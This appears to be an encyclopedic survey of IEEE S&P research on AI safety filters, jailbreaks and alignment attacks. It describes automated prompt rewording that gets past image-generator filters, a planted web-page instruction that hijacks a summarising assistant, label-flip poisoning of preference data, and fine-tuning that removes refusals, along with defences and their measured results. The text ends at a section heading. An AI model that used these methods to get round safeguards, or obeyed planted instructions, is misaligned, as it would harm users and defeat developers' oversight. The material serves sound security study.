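# Safety filters and jailbreaks at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

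## What safety filters and alignment are, and how the symposium works

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) is a yearly research conference on computer security. Since 2024 it has published a series of papers on safety measures for generative AI, covering language models, which write text, and text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Developers want these systems to refuse some requests, such as those for weapon instructions or for violent or sexual images. The researchers study whether the safety measures still work when someone tries to defeat them.

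That is a harder test than ordinary use. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 forbidden requests works well against people who ask once and give up, but someone who can keep rephrasing and resubmitting a request needs only one attempt to get through.

### Four places to put a defence

Safety alignment is training a model to refuse harmful requests. Safety filters are separate checks on the prompt before it reaches the model, on the output before the user sees it, or on both together. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, uses the broader term "guardrail" for any external mechanism that monitors and controls a language model's inputs and outputs, so a safety filter is one kind of guardrail.

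Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off toxic fumes when mixed, in order to store them separately. Another user asks the same chatbot how to make poison gas to use on people.

Both requests first go through the prompt check. The simplest check is a list of banned words, but a list that includes "toxic" blocks both the parent and the poisoner. A classifier does better because it scores the request as a whole, after developers train it on examples of harmful and harmless text. It lets the parent through and blocks the poisoner if he asks openly. Blocking him at this stage also saves the computing needed to run the large model.

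If the poisoner disguises his request well enough to pass the filter, it reaches the model, and alignment then has to stop it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the usual training in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Developers first show the model sample answers written by people. Then people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. A model trained this way should answer the parent and refuse the poisoner.

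If the model answers the poisoner anyway, the output check examines the answer. The answer to the parent names the same chemicals, but as a warning, so a good check lets it pass. The answer to the poisoner contains instructions, which appear in plain text however cleverly he phrased the question.

But an attacker can sometimes get the model to word its answer so that it looks innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found this weakness in an earlier defence built by their employer Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. That defence had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the answer alongside the question while the model is still writing. This changes nothing for the parent, but the poisoner's odd-looking answer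 is much easier to recognise next to his odd-looking question.

Paid testers then attacked both versions. They found 13 serious breaches of the older system in 695,000 queries and 2 of the newer one in 226,000, which is about half the rate. This difference is only suggestive, because two breaches are too few for a firm comparison and the two systems guarded different Claude models. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run. Cunningham and colleagues later cut the cost by screening all traffic with a very cheap check on the model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes while writing, and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew answers to all eight forbidden test questions as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

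Image generators have a similar set of filters. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into text-based filters, which check the prompt; image-based filters, which check the picture; and text-image filters, which use both kinds of information. Its example of the last kind is the filter that comes with the open model Stable Diffusion. This filter converts the finished picture into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for a fixed set of 17 unsafe concepts. It does not use the user's prompt, so it lacks the feature of exchange classifiers that mattered most to Anthropic.

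If two of these layers each miss one attack in ten, and miss them independently, an attack gets past both one time in a hundred. NIST recommends layers as extra assurance but warns that a detection system can fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. This is plausible when the detector is itself a language model with similar training, because a disguise that works on one may well work on the other. In that case, the second layer adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

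### Why a filter and alignment fail differently

A filter sits outside the model, so the company that runs it can change its threshold or replace it without retraining the model, and can put the same filter in front of several models. But it protects only a service the company operates, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

Alignment is part of every copy of the model, because training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. NIST describes attackers who undo alignment by fine-tuning a model, that is, training it further on data of their choosing, until it stops refusing. Alignment also has gaps when the weights are left unchanged. General training enables a model to process a wider range of inputs than safety training covers, so the model can process some requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. Models are also trained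 to follow users' instructions, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes following instructions conflict with refusing.

An attack on a finished product has to get past both the filter and the model's alignment. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak of a guarded model as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model produces content that a judge classes as harmful. A prompt therefore fails if it passes the filter but the model refuses it, or if it would fool the model alone but the filter blocks it first. Testing only the model or only the filter won't show a company how well its filtered service resists attacks.

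### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. They want content for themselves that the filters or alignment are meant to withhold, and they write an input to get it.

In prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party and the user is the victim. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search assistant that summarises web pages. An attacker plants an instruction in a page he controls, telling the model to send readers to a malicious site. When a user asks for a summary, the model treats the planted text as an instruction and directs the user to that site. A harmful-content filter may miss this, because a sentence recommending a website is not harmful on its face.

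The attack is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. The terminology is not quite settled. NIST calls the web-page case indirect prompt injection, and calls it direct prompt injection when the user types instructions meant to override the developer's. Liu and colleagues use "prompt injection," without a qualifier, for instructions planted in the data.

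DataSentinel, which appeared at S&P in 2025, detects such planted instructions. The defender picks a random secret string and asks a separate language model to repeat it and ignore the suspect document that follows. If the model repeats the string, the document is probably clean. If it doesn't, something in the document has distracted it. Earlier researchers had used this method with an ordinary model. For DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be *more* easily distracted, so that even a subtle injection would stop it from repeating the string, while still training it to repeat the string when the document was clean.

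They set up the training as a game in rounds. In each round, an automated attacker searches for injections that evade the detector and still hijack the application's main model. The detector then trains on those injections and on clean documents. Against nine known attacks, the finished detector missed at most 7% of contaminated inputs and almost never flagged a clean one. The older version of the trick missed up to 21% of injections made by automated optimisation and, on its worst task, wrongly flagged 10% of clean inputs.

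The inventors ran these tests themselves, by default on small open models of seven and eight billion parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is less effective when an attacker wants the application to do its normal job badly, such as passing a spam message as genuine, because he may not need to plant an instruction.

### Threat models and the two rates

None of these numbers means much without a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST classifies capabilities by what the attacker controls. Jailbreaking a chatbot requires only query access, the ability to send prompts. Planting an instruction in a web page requires control of a resource that the model will process, and fine-tuning away the refusals requires control of the model.

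An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from everything, including the weights, to almost nothing. With closed-box access, which many researchers call black-box, the attacker sees the inputs and outputs but not the internals. The attacker in *SneakyPrompt* has this access to the online image generator. He pays for each query and gets back either a picture or a notice that the filter has blocked it.

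Attacks that assume less are more worrying because more people could carry them out. A defence is more convincing when it assumes a more capable attacker, so Liu and colleagues let their attacker know the application's model, the detector's weights and the wording of the detector's instruction, and withheld only the secret string.

With a threat model fixed, researchers can count. The attack success rate is

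(attempts that yield the forbidden content) / (all attempts)

and the false positive rate is

(harmless inputs that the filter blocks) / (all harmless inputs).

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, so 80 successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 8%. The number of successes depends on the judge, which may be a person or another language model. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that would actually help a wrongdoer. Cunningham and colleagues used a strict rule, and a looser one would have found more successes in the same transcripts. They counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did, and they counted an attack as serious only if it got such answers to more than five of the eight questions.

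The false positive rate looks like the less important number until one remembers how rare attacks are. Imagine a service that receives a million harmless requests and 100 forbidden ones. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% that catches 95 of the 100 will also turn away 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues expect developers to abandon a detector like that. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic and the newer system flagged 0.05%, or 3,800 and 500 requests in a million. (Real traffic includes some forbidden requests, so these are not quite false positive rates.)

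A filter can achieve an attack success rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false positive rate of zero by blocking nothing. A paper that reports only one of these rates therefore doesn't show the tradeoff between them.

### How S&P chooses and checks papers

S&P has met every year since 1980. The 47th meeting took place in San Francisco in May 2026, and the 48th will be in Montreal in May 2027. The 2026 meeting had two submission cycles, with papers due in June and November 2025. According to the symposium's 2026 call for papers, authors submit anonymously, and reviewers reject some papers early. Authors whose papers remain can answer questions before the committee accepts or rejects them. There is no conditional acceptance, and a rejected paper cannot be resubmitted until a year after it was submitted. Each accepted paper carries a short public note with the committee's reasons for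 accepting it and any remaining concerns.

Papers on attacks face further rules. Researchers who find a vulnerability must normally tell the vendor by the deadline for responding to reviewers, and an ethics committee examines papers that reviewers flag. Finding a vulnerability isn't enough for a paper to be accepted. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, one member of the 2026 committee recalls that only 2 of the 20 papers they reviewed were accepted, though this small sample doesn't give the symposium's overall acceptance rate. The reviewer says many of the others had found real, previously unknown vulnerabilities but read like technical write-ups.

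Since 2010 the symposium has also accepted Systematization of Knowledge (SoK) papers, which organise and test existing work. The organisers explained in their *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions* that researchers seemed to forget earlier work and to produce too many small results that did not add up to better understanding. Reviewers hold an SoK to the same standard as other papers but judge it on its treatment of existing work, so it need not contain a new attack or defence. Two of the 2026 SoK papers measure jailbreak defences.

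After a paper is accepted, its authors can submit their artifacts (such as code, data and models) to a separate committee, and at least two of its members examine each submission. Under the symposium's 2026 artifact rules, the committee can award three badges. Artifact Available certifies that the material is public and in permanent storage, but not that the code runs. Artifact Functional certifies that the committee found the material documented, complete and usable on machines other than the authors' own. Artifact Reproduced certifies that committee members used the material to obtain the paper's main results themselves, within an allowed tolerance and sometimes on a smaller scale.

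In the symposium's *Accepted Artifacts* list for 2026, one of the two SoK papers on jailbreaks has all three badges. EnchTable, a method for carrying safety alignment over to fine-tuned models, has only the first. Authors choose whether to take part and which badges to try for, so the missing badges don't count against it. Even the Reproduced badge means only that others got the published result when they ran the experiment. A filter that blocked the attacks in that experiment may still fail against one the authors never tried.

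## SneakyPrompt and the testing of image-generator filters

Until 2023, researchers got past image generators' filters largely by hand, writing prompts from scratch or from templates. Yang and four colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities investigated whether a program could do this instead, and how efficiently. They posted a first version of their paper in May 2023 and presented it at S&P in 2024.

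Yang and colleagues' program, SneakyPrompt, starts from a request that a filter has blocked. It automatically searches for other wording that gets past the filter but that the generator still interprets as the same request. They required the new picture to be close in meaning to the withheld one, because an attacker gains nothing by getting a harmless picture past a filter.

The closed-box attacker pays for each query, so his cost depends on how many he makes. He also has a text encoder on his own computer, the component that turns a prompt into the numbers that steer an image generator. Free encoders are available, and his doesn't have to match the target's. SneakyPrompt got past Stable Diffusion's built-in filter every time, whether the attacker's encoder was identical to the target's or only similar. The researchers ran everything on two gaming graphics cards.

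SneakyPrompt tested six filters on Stable Diffusion: its built-in filter, a list of banned words, a prompt classifier, and three image classifiers. It also attacked DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's paid service, without knowing how that filter worked. GPT-3.5 wrote 200 requests for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images and 100 for pictures of cats and dogs. One of the image classifiers blocked cats and dogs, which let the team demonstrate the attack without producing anything offensive.

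### What got past the filters

The main measure is the bypass rate, the share of SneakyPrompt's finished prompts that pass the filter. The reuse column includes only prompts that had already worked once.

| Filter | Plain requests blocked | Bypass, first use | Bypass, reuse | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's own | 63% | 100% | 69% | 10 |
| Banned-word list | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
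| Prompt classifier | 94% | 79% | 100% | 20 |
| Picture classifier | 75% | 100% | 72% | 17 |
| Picture classifier using CLIP, an image-and-text model | 82% | 100% | 70% | 22 |
| Cat-and-dog picture classifier | 81% | 99% | 59% | 17 |
| DALL·E 2's own | 100% | 57% | 100% | 24 |

The banned-word list blocked every undisguised request, but the attack bypassed it in about two queries. Stable Diffusion's own filter let 37% of undisguised requests through.

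DALL·E 2 resisted SneakyPrompt best, and the prompt classifier came second. Yang and colleagues attribute the classifier's strength to its size, 67 million weights against 2.3 million or fewer for the others. The size difference is weak evidence, because the smallest of the trained classifiers, the one using CLIP, took more queries to bypass than any other filter on Stable Diffusion. Yang and colleagues also can't rule out that the prompt classifier was just stricter, because they did not measure false positives.

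Reuse matters because attackers share prompts. A generator starts each picture from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture every time, and a picture filter may catch a later one. A prompt filter checks the same text each time and gives the same result. The prompt classifier was the hardest of the six filters to bypass the first time, but once a prompt had passed, it offered no protection against that prompt until someone updated it.

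SneakyPrompt's altered prompts reduced image quality somewhat. The researchers measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which rises as two collections of images grow less alike. Compared with a collection of real unsafe images, pictures from unfiltered Stable Diffusion scored 113, and pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. SneakyPrompt's pictures scored between 129 and 184 on Stable Diffusion and 187 on DALL·E 2. The DALL·E 2 prompts passed the filter every time the team reused them, but the score rose to 243, meaning the pictures were further from what the attacker wanted.

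Older methods did worse than SneakyPrompt, mainly because they needed more queries. Three general tools for fooling text classifiers got past Stable Diffusion's own filter in 94% to 100% of cases, but they needed three to five times as many queries, and at most 39% of their prompts worked again. Trying words at random succeeded every time but took an average of 1,094 queries. Against DALL·E 2, five of the six earlier methods never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1% of the time, so testing with only those methods would have made its filter seem nearly unbreakable.

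The team also tested a rule that blocks any prompt containing a non-English word. The rule cut one older tool's success rate from 100% to 36%. SneakyPrompt switched to ordinary English words, and its success rate fell by about four percentage points on average, but it needed three extra queries.

### Why a filter and a generator disagree

The prompt classifier used as a filter is a separate model from the image generator. It was trained on Reddit posts that people had labelled, whereas an image generator is trained on pictures and their captions. Wording that the filter does not associate with forbidden content can therefore still steer the generator towards a forbidden picture.

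Yang and colleagues found that the prompt classifier gave the original requests, on average, a 98% probability of being unsafe and the reworded ones 48%, just under the 50% at which it blocks. The pictures changed far less, with their similarity to the original request, on a separate automatic scale, falling from 0.298 to 0.267. An operator could lower the threshold to catch these prompts, but that would also block more harmless ones, and an attacker could run the search again until a prompt scored below the new threshold.

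A second filter adds no protection if it misses every attack that the first one misses. Suppose a service has a prompt filter that misses 10% of attacks and an image filter that misses 20%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the prompt filter. If the filters fail independently, the image filter misses 20 of those 100, and 2% of all attacks succeed. But if every attack that gets past the prompt filter also gets past the image filter, all 100 succeed, or 10%, the same as with no image filter.

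Retries widen the gap between a 2% and a 10% chance of success per attempt. Over 25 attempts, roughly the number SneakyPrompt needed against DALL·E 2, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 40% in the first case and 93% in the second. These figures assume that attempts are independent, and a program that learns from every refusal should do better.

Filters do fail together in practice. *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models* (2025) examined pictures that are harmful because of how their written words and imagery combine. Banned-word lists, prompt filters and image filters can each work on the material they are meant to check and still miss the combination. The tested generators produced unsafe content in about 10% to 70% of cases, and DALL·E 3 was among the worst.

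### Proposed defences and the limits of the study

Yang and colleagues recommend adversarial training, which adds the prompts an attack finds to the filter's training examples. They also discuss editing a generator so that it can no longer produce forbidden content, but they expect their search to work there too, since it needs only the system's output.

The SneakyPrompt researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI through its online portal and by email, but received no reply. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, discussed it with them on a video call and wanted to work with them on stronger filters.

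The study's NSFW requests test only some of the 11 categories that DALL·E 2's filter covered, which included hate, harassment and self-harm. Both generators date from 2022, and the results can't be applied to later products without new tests.

### DALL·E 3 and other later generators

Two papers at S&P in 2025 reported such tests, again with closed-box attackers. In *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) reused SneakyPrompt's 200 requests against three versions of Stable Diffusion, and half of them against DALL·E 3 to save money. Fuzz testing means feeding a program many varied inputs to find its faults. They counted a success when the system returned a picture that scored close enough to the original request on an automatic measure.

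Their program beat Stable Diffusion's own filter, the banned-word list and the two NSFW picture classifiers every time. The prompt classifier, the strongest of the six filters in the SneakyPrompt study, was again the strongest, but the program still beat it in 82% to 90% of cases. The program succeeded against DALL·E 3 about 80% of the time, in about 15 queries.

The 80% figure calls for some caution because the DALL·E 3 pictures had an FID of more than 300 when compared with real unsafe images, slightly worse than the 299 for cats and dogs. Dong and colleagues may well be right that this is due to DALL·E 3's distinctive style, but the high FID leaves some doubt about how many of the pictures OpenAI would have wanted to block.

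SneakyPrompt's prompts often contain gibberish, so an operator might block any text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The newer program from Dong and colleagues writes ordinary sentences, and its bypass rate stayed at 100% when they added such a check to Stable Diffusion's own filter. They also tested three defences that make a generator draw something harmless in place of the forbidden picture, including two that edit the generator itself. The program got past them in 81% to 94% of cases. Dong and colleagues still consider removing concepts from the generator more promising than ordinary filters.

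SneakyPrompt also suggests blocking users who repeatedly trigger the filter. This makes sense against an automated search, which triggers many refusals, but does little against someone who copies a prompt that already works.

The attack program ran on open models without safety training. The researchers did not use GPT-4 because its safeguards stop it from processing sensitive content, although they expect a more capable model would make the attack stronger.

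In *Modifier Unlocked*, Liu, Ma and colleagues tested four commercial or widely used generators, assuming an attacker who is an ordinary subscriber and needs no programming skill. They separately measured the share of requested pictures that the system returned and the attack success rate, which is the share of requested pictures that an automatic classifier judged to be forbidden. In one test the subject itself was forbidden, and in the other the attack tried to get a sexual or gory picture of a harmless subject, such as a ship or a frog.

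| Generator | Forbidden subject: returned | Forbidden subject: judged forbidden | Harmless subject: returned | Harmless subject: judged forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 72% | 45% | 89% | 83% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 54% | 20% | 83% | 71% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 89% | 78% | 94% | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 68% | 100% | 63% |

Stable Diffusion 3 never refused, but about a third of its images were acceptable, so a bypass rate alone would have overstated the harm. Imagen 3 was the most resistant model when the subject was forbidden, but it was much less resistant when the subject was harmless.

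The figures for harmless subjects are harder to interpret. A gory frog might be a reasonable request from someone illustrating a horror story, and Liu, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the line between art and forbidden content is often unclear. No one manually checked the classifier's results. The team also switched off any feature that rewrites or improves a user's prompt, so the tests did not fully match what customers use.

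They ran SneakyPrompt on the same four systems, using forbidden subjects. Its attack success rate was 2% to 18% for sexual images and 6% to 39% for gory ones, compared with 18% to 62% and 21% to 89% for their own attack. Newer systems thus seem to resist SneakyPrompt fairly well. However, the comparison comes from the inventors of a rival method, and a drop in one attack's success is weak evidence that a product is safer when another attack succeeds several times as often.

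DALL·E 3 also seems to have more layers of filtering than DALL·E 2. Liu, Ma and colleagues found that it refused some requests after about 2.5 seconds and others after 7 to 30 seconds, which suggests one check on the prompt and another on the image as it forms. The results of reusing successful prompts are consistent with this. Every prompt that bypassed DALL·E 2's filter once did so again, as one would expect if the filter checked mainly the text, but only 68% to 70% of Dong and colleagues' successful prompts worked again on DALL·E 3.

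As a defence, Liu, Ma and colleagues gave the generators a list of things to keep out of every picture. The average attack success rate fell from 53% to 38% for forbidden subjects and from 74% to 53% for harmless ones. These reductions are probably close to the best case, because the list came from the attack's own vocabulary, which a company facing a new attack would not have. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers, and OpenAI and Google acknowledged them. The researchers withheld the full attack code and the prompts it generated.

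### Filters since 2025

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) offers a wider test than the 200 prompts that SneakyPrompt made standard. It contains 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories of risk and explains why the picture resulting from each prompt would be harmful. The paper compares attacks, external filters and defences inside the generator, and concludes that current models still carry significant risks. It also introduces an image checker that uses these explanations and clearly outperformed existing detectors.

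Attacks have become easier to carry out. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) did without automated search. Its attackers wrote ordinary sentences and had no access to the model's internals, and their highest success rate on recent systems was 74%. This shows that an attacker doesn't need a program or a budget for queries.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* that image generators remain vulnerable whether they use safety filters or safety training inside the generator itself. Three of SneakyPrompt's five inventors are on that team.

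Some newer products are agents that plan a picture and make it in several steps with different tools. *OrchJail* shows that individually harmless steps can together produce a forbidden result. A filter that checks each instruction separately would find nothing to block, so the service would have to check the whole sequence or the finished picture.

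## Language-model alignment as a security problem after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2024, S&P was publishing research on whether attackers could bypass a language model's own refusals, as well as research on image generators' filters.

The session titles are a poor guide to this research. The 2025 proceedings (IEEE, 2025) list eight papers in a session named "LLM Security", and none of their titles mentions alignment. Two are the image-generator studies *Modifier Unlocked* and *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*. The rest deal with users' privacy concerns, chatbot app stores, misused custom chatbots, stolen prompts, prompt injection, and ways to stop AI developers from training on music. The alignment papers were in other sessions. One on corrupted preference data was in "ML Attacks", and one on repairing alignment after fine-tuning was in "ML Defenses", along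 with DataSentinel.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists four machine-learning topics: the confidentiality of data, the integrity and availability of systems, new attacks, and the verification of security properties. It does not list alignment by name, and the organisers may reject a paper without full review if it has no clear application to security or privacy. An alignment paper therefore needs to involve an attacker, or at least a failure that an attacker could exploit. EnchTable met that standard in 2026. It appears in a list of artifacts, but that list covers only papers whose authors submitted material, so it can't be used to tell whether alignment is taking up more of the programme.

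### What an adversary changes

Developers often measure alignment by asking a model a fixed set of harmful questions and calculating how often it refuses. As with filters, a high average refusal rate gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The attacker can also study the developer's response and adapt to it. Alignment is a security property only if it still holds after the attacker adapts.

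It also has to hold wherever the attacker has access. The poisoner in the earlier example could only type requests into a chatbot. Other attackers don't need a cleverly worded prompt, because they can see more of a model's output than the finished text, contribute to the human feedback used in training, or supply data for fine-tuning.

### Outputs and preference data

A language model writes by ranking candidates for the next word or word fragment and picking one. In *On Large Language Models' Resilience to Coercive Interrogation* (S&P 2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues considered an attacker who can see the top candidates at every step. They concluded in the 2023 preprint, *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs*, that aligned open models have very limited resistance to such an attacker. A company can withhold these rankings from users of a closed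 service, but anyone who downloads an open model can see them.

Preference data enters earlier, when people's comparisons of answers train the reward model, the second model used in alignment. If someone reverses a label so that poison-gas instructions count as better than a refusal, the reward model is trained to score the instructions higher. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, point out that people often give this feedback anonymously. Because preferences are subjective, a suspicious label also can't be checked against a correct answer. They found that an attacker who reverses a small share of the comparisons can often promote or demote a chosen outcome, and that existing defences against other kinds of poisoned data had limited effect.

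*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence for a newer training method that learns from the comparisons directly, without a reward model. Each answer has a set of numerical features, and the defender gives each pair the score

s = β × (length of the difference between the two answers' features),

where β is a constant of the training method. Reversing a label changes the sign of the difference but not its length. The defender can therefore work out how much harm a reversal *could* do to each pair without knowing which labels the attacker reversed. The simple version of the defence discards the K pairs with the highest scores, and a gentler version keeps more of the information in them.

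The drawback is that the highest-scoring pairs also have the most influence on training when their labels have not been reversed. The paper therefore divides the total error into the error the defence would cause on clean data and the error from the reversed labels that remain. Raising K to reduce the second usually increases the first.

### Why fine-tuning weakens refusals

Companies fine-tune models to get good performance on a narrow task cheaply. Suppose a company wants a model to turn plain English into database queries. Training adjusts the weights to make the queries more accurate, but the examples contain no harmful requests, so training doesn't check that the model still refuses them. Because the same weights affect both behaviours, a change that improves the queries may disturb the refusals.

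Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, measured how often this happens. (This Yang is not the lead author of SneakyPrompt.) They fine-tuned five open models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, on five tasks such as writing database queries and summarising chats. They then asked each model 700 harmful questions and had another language model judge the answers.

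Training on clean data did little damage. The share of harmful questions answered rose clearly only for Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. The worst case was Mistral trained to write computer commands, where the share rose from 11.7% to 21.3%. Gemma 2B became very slightly safer on every task, and the two Llama 2 models never answered more than 1.3% of the harmful questions.

*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger accidental loss of safety. Meta's aligned version of Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the study's harmful questions before fine-tuning on a public collection of coding conversations, and to 27.3% afterward. The training made four passes through the data, compared with one in the other study, which may explain part of the difference.

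Their most striking figure, 80.2% for a downloaded coding model, is harder to interpret because their threat model includes products fine-tuned from a base model that never had safety training. If the coding model is one of these, it never had some of the alignment it appears to have lost.

Harmful training data damages a model's safety far more than clean data does. Yang, Tao and colleagues mixed 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs into about 77,600 database examples, roughly one in 780, and Gemma 2B then answered 51% of harmful questions. The Llama 2 models still answered fewer than 3%, but they answered more as the number of harmful pairs increased. With 1,500 pairs, models answered more than half the harmful questions in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task. Performance on four of the five tasks hardly changed, so a company that tested only task performance would not have noticed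 the loss of safety.

Screening the training data helps, but not enough. The researchers ran five moderation tools on the 1,500 harmful questions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, flagged 1,108, and the worst flagged 602. After training on the 392 that GPT-4o missed, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen still answered between 26% and 51% of harmful questions, depending on the task.

### Repair by restoring old weights

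Yang, Tao and colleagues propose to repair the model after fine-tuning. They consider both customers who may be trying to remove the refusals when they fine-tune a company's private model, such as OpenAI's, and honest developers who damage an open model by accident when they fine-tune it.

The method relies on a pattern in the model's internal activations. The researchers averaged these activations over many harmful prompts and called the result the harmful direction. Harmless prompts gave a different average, which they called the aligned direction. To test whether these directions affect refusals, they shifted the models' activations away from the harmful direction and towards the aligned one. Models that had answered 0% to 12% of harmful questions then answered 45% to 82%, which is good evidence that the directions help to control refusals rather than merely accompany them.

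The repair has four steps:

1. Run 256 harmful prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned one, and compute the harmful direction in each, two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. Measure the gap between the two directions, and calculate how each weight up to that point affects it.
3. Find the weights for which going back to the original value would narrow the gap, and restore the most influential 0.2% of them.
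4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, stopping if performance on the task falls by more than 5%.

The third step uses a simple rule. Let *g* be the rate at which the gap grows as a weight increases. The program considers restoring a weight only if

*g* × (fine-tuned value − original value) > 0.

Each weight either keeps its fine-tuned value or returns to the one it had before. If *g* is positive, the weight needs to decrease, and restoring it does that only if fine-tuning had increased it. Even 20 full rounds can restore no more than about 4% of the weights.

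If the first five rounds lower the model's task performance too much, the program starts again and adds a rollback. After each round, it reverses the fifth of the restorations that most disturbed the aligned direction. This requires a way to test task performance, which a company repairing an untrustworthy customer's model may not have. The program used the rollback for only 9 models, and the repair worked about as well without it.

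Repairing 125 fine-tuned models reduced the average share of harmful questions they answered from 33.25% to 1.74%, but also lowered task performance by 2.9%. The repair took about 80 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 170 minutes for one with 13 billion. A faster version cut these times by around 40%.

Some results were weaker than the average. On a second set of harmful questions, the Mistral model trained to detect toxic prompts still answered 47% after repair, compared with 35.5% before fine-tuning. The researchers also tried three newer models and report that all returned to their original level. Their figures don't quite support this for the largest, Qwen 2.5 32B, which answered 2.4% of harmful questions originally and 4.3% to 5.1% after repair. That is still far below the 51% to 55% it answered after fine-tuning and before repair.

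A repaired model might also refuse too much. In all five main models, the repair moved the aligned direction closer to the original harmful direction than it had been before fine-tuning. Yang, Tao and colleagues treat this as an added benefit, because some models ended up refusing harmful questions that the original had answered. But it could also make a model more likely to refuse harmless questions, such as a parent asking which cleaning products give off toxic fumes. The study tested the fine-tuned tasks and some general abilities, and these tests would not reveal such refusals.

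A simpler remedy is to add examples of refusals to the training data. When these resembled the harmful examples, the method worked well on some models and barely reduced task performance. Gemma answered 0.1% of harmful questions, compared with 1.1% after the weight repair. The method was less dependable when the refusals came from a different source, and Mistral still answered 36%. A company rarely knows in advance what harmful data a customer will submit, so the second result is probably the better guide to how the method would work in practice.

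### EnchTable and the transfer of alignment

EnchTable transfers alignment from an aligned model to a fine-tuned one. The two models must have the same architecture, and the method also needs the pre-trained model that was fine-tuned. It doesn't need the fine-tuning data, and it can be used on a model that had no safety training to begin with.

The defender first trains a copy of the aligned model on harmful answers to make it unsafe. Subtracting the copy's weights from the aligned model's gives a "safety vector", the differences in weights between a model that refuses and one that doesn't. Ordinary training would mix these differences with many unrelated ones, so Wu, Li and colleagues train the copy under a constraint that treats the model's output as a linear function of small weight changes. In theory, this keeps the effects of different changes more separate.

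The defender makes the vector once for each architecture and can then reuse it. Adding it at full strength could damage the model's skills, so EnchTable scales it in two ways. It first shrinks the whole vector to about a tenth of the size of the changes that fine-tuning made. Then, in each layer of the network, it measures how much the main patterns in the safety vector overlap with those in the fine-tuning changes. The new weights in a layer are

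fine-tuned weights + *a* × e^(−*s*) × safety vector,

where *a* is the overall scaling and *s* is the overlap. If there is no overlap, e^(−*s*) equals 1 and the layer gets the full scaled vector. As the overlap grows, the addition shrinks towards zero.

The table gives results for the version the researchers tested most widely. This version changes only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another. The task score is the share of test problems the model solved.

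| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, code | 80.2% | 2.9% | 67.4% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3, maths | 47.1% | 0.9% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3, medicine | 8.3% | 0.3% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| Aligned Llama 3, further trained on code | 27.3% | 5.1% | 60.1% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, code | 32.4% | 5.4% | 68.3% | 72.6% |
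| Mistral, code | 64.8% | 15.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% |

A version that instead changes some of the other layers did better on the first three models. It cut unsafe answers to 1.9% or less and lowered task scores by at most 3 percentage points.

EnchTable's main advantage over earlier methods is consistency. A rival method, TSVM, made the Llama 3 coding and maths models even safer, but it left the medical model giving unsafe answers 24% of the time, three times as often as before. On the Qwen model, TSVM and two other methods reduced the output to gibberish. However, an older method, SafeLoRA, was safer than EnchTable on the aligned Llama 3 trained further on code, where it cut unsafe answers to 2.7% with a slightly larger loss in task score.

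The method's success also depends heavily on its components and settings. When the researchers used a model without safety training as the source, unsafe answers on the coding task stayed at 73%. They stayed at 81% without the two scaling steps and at 64% without the special training constraint. The coding model became as safe as Meta's aligned model only when the vector's overall strength was within a fairly narrow range. In its public review, the S&P committee mentions the possible burden of this tuning and asks for tests on more tasks and more recent models. All the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

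### Attackers who know about the repair

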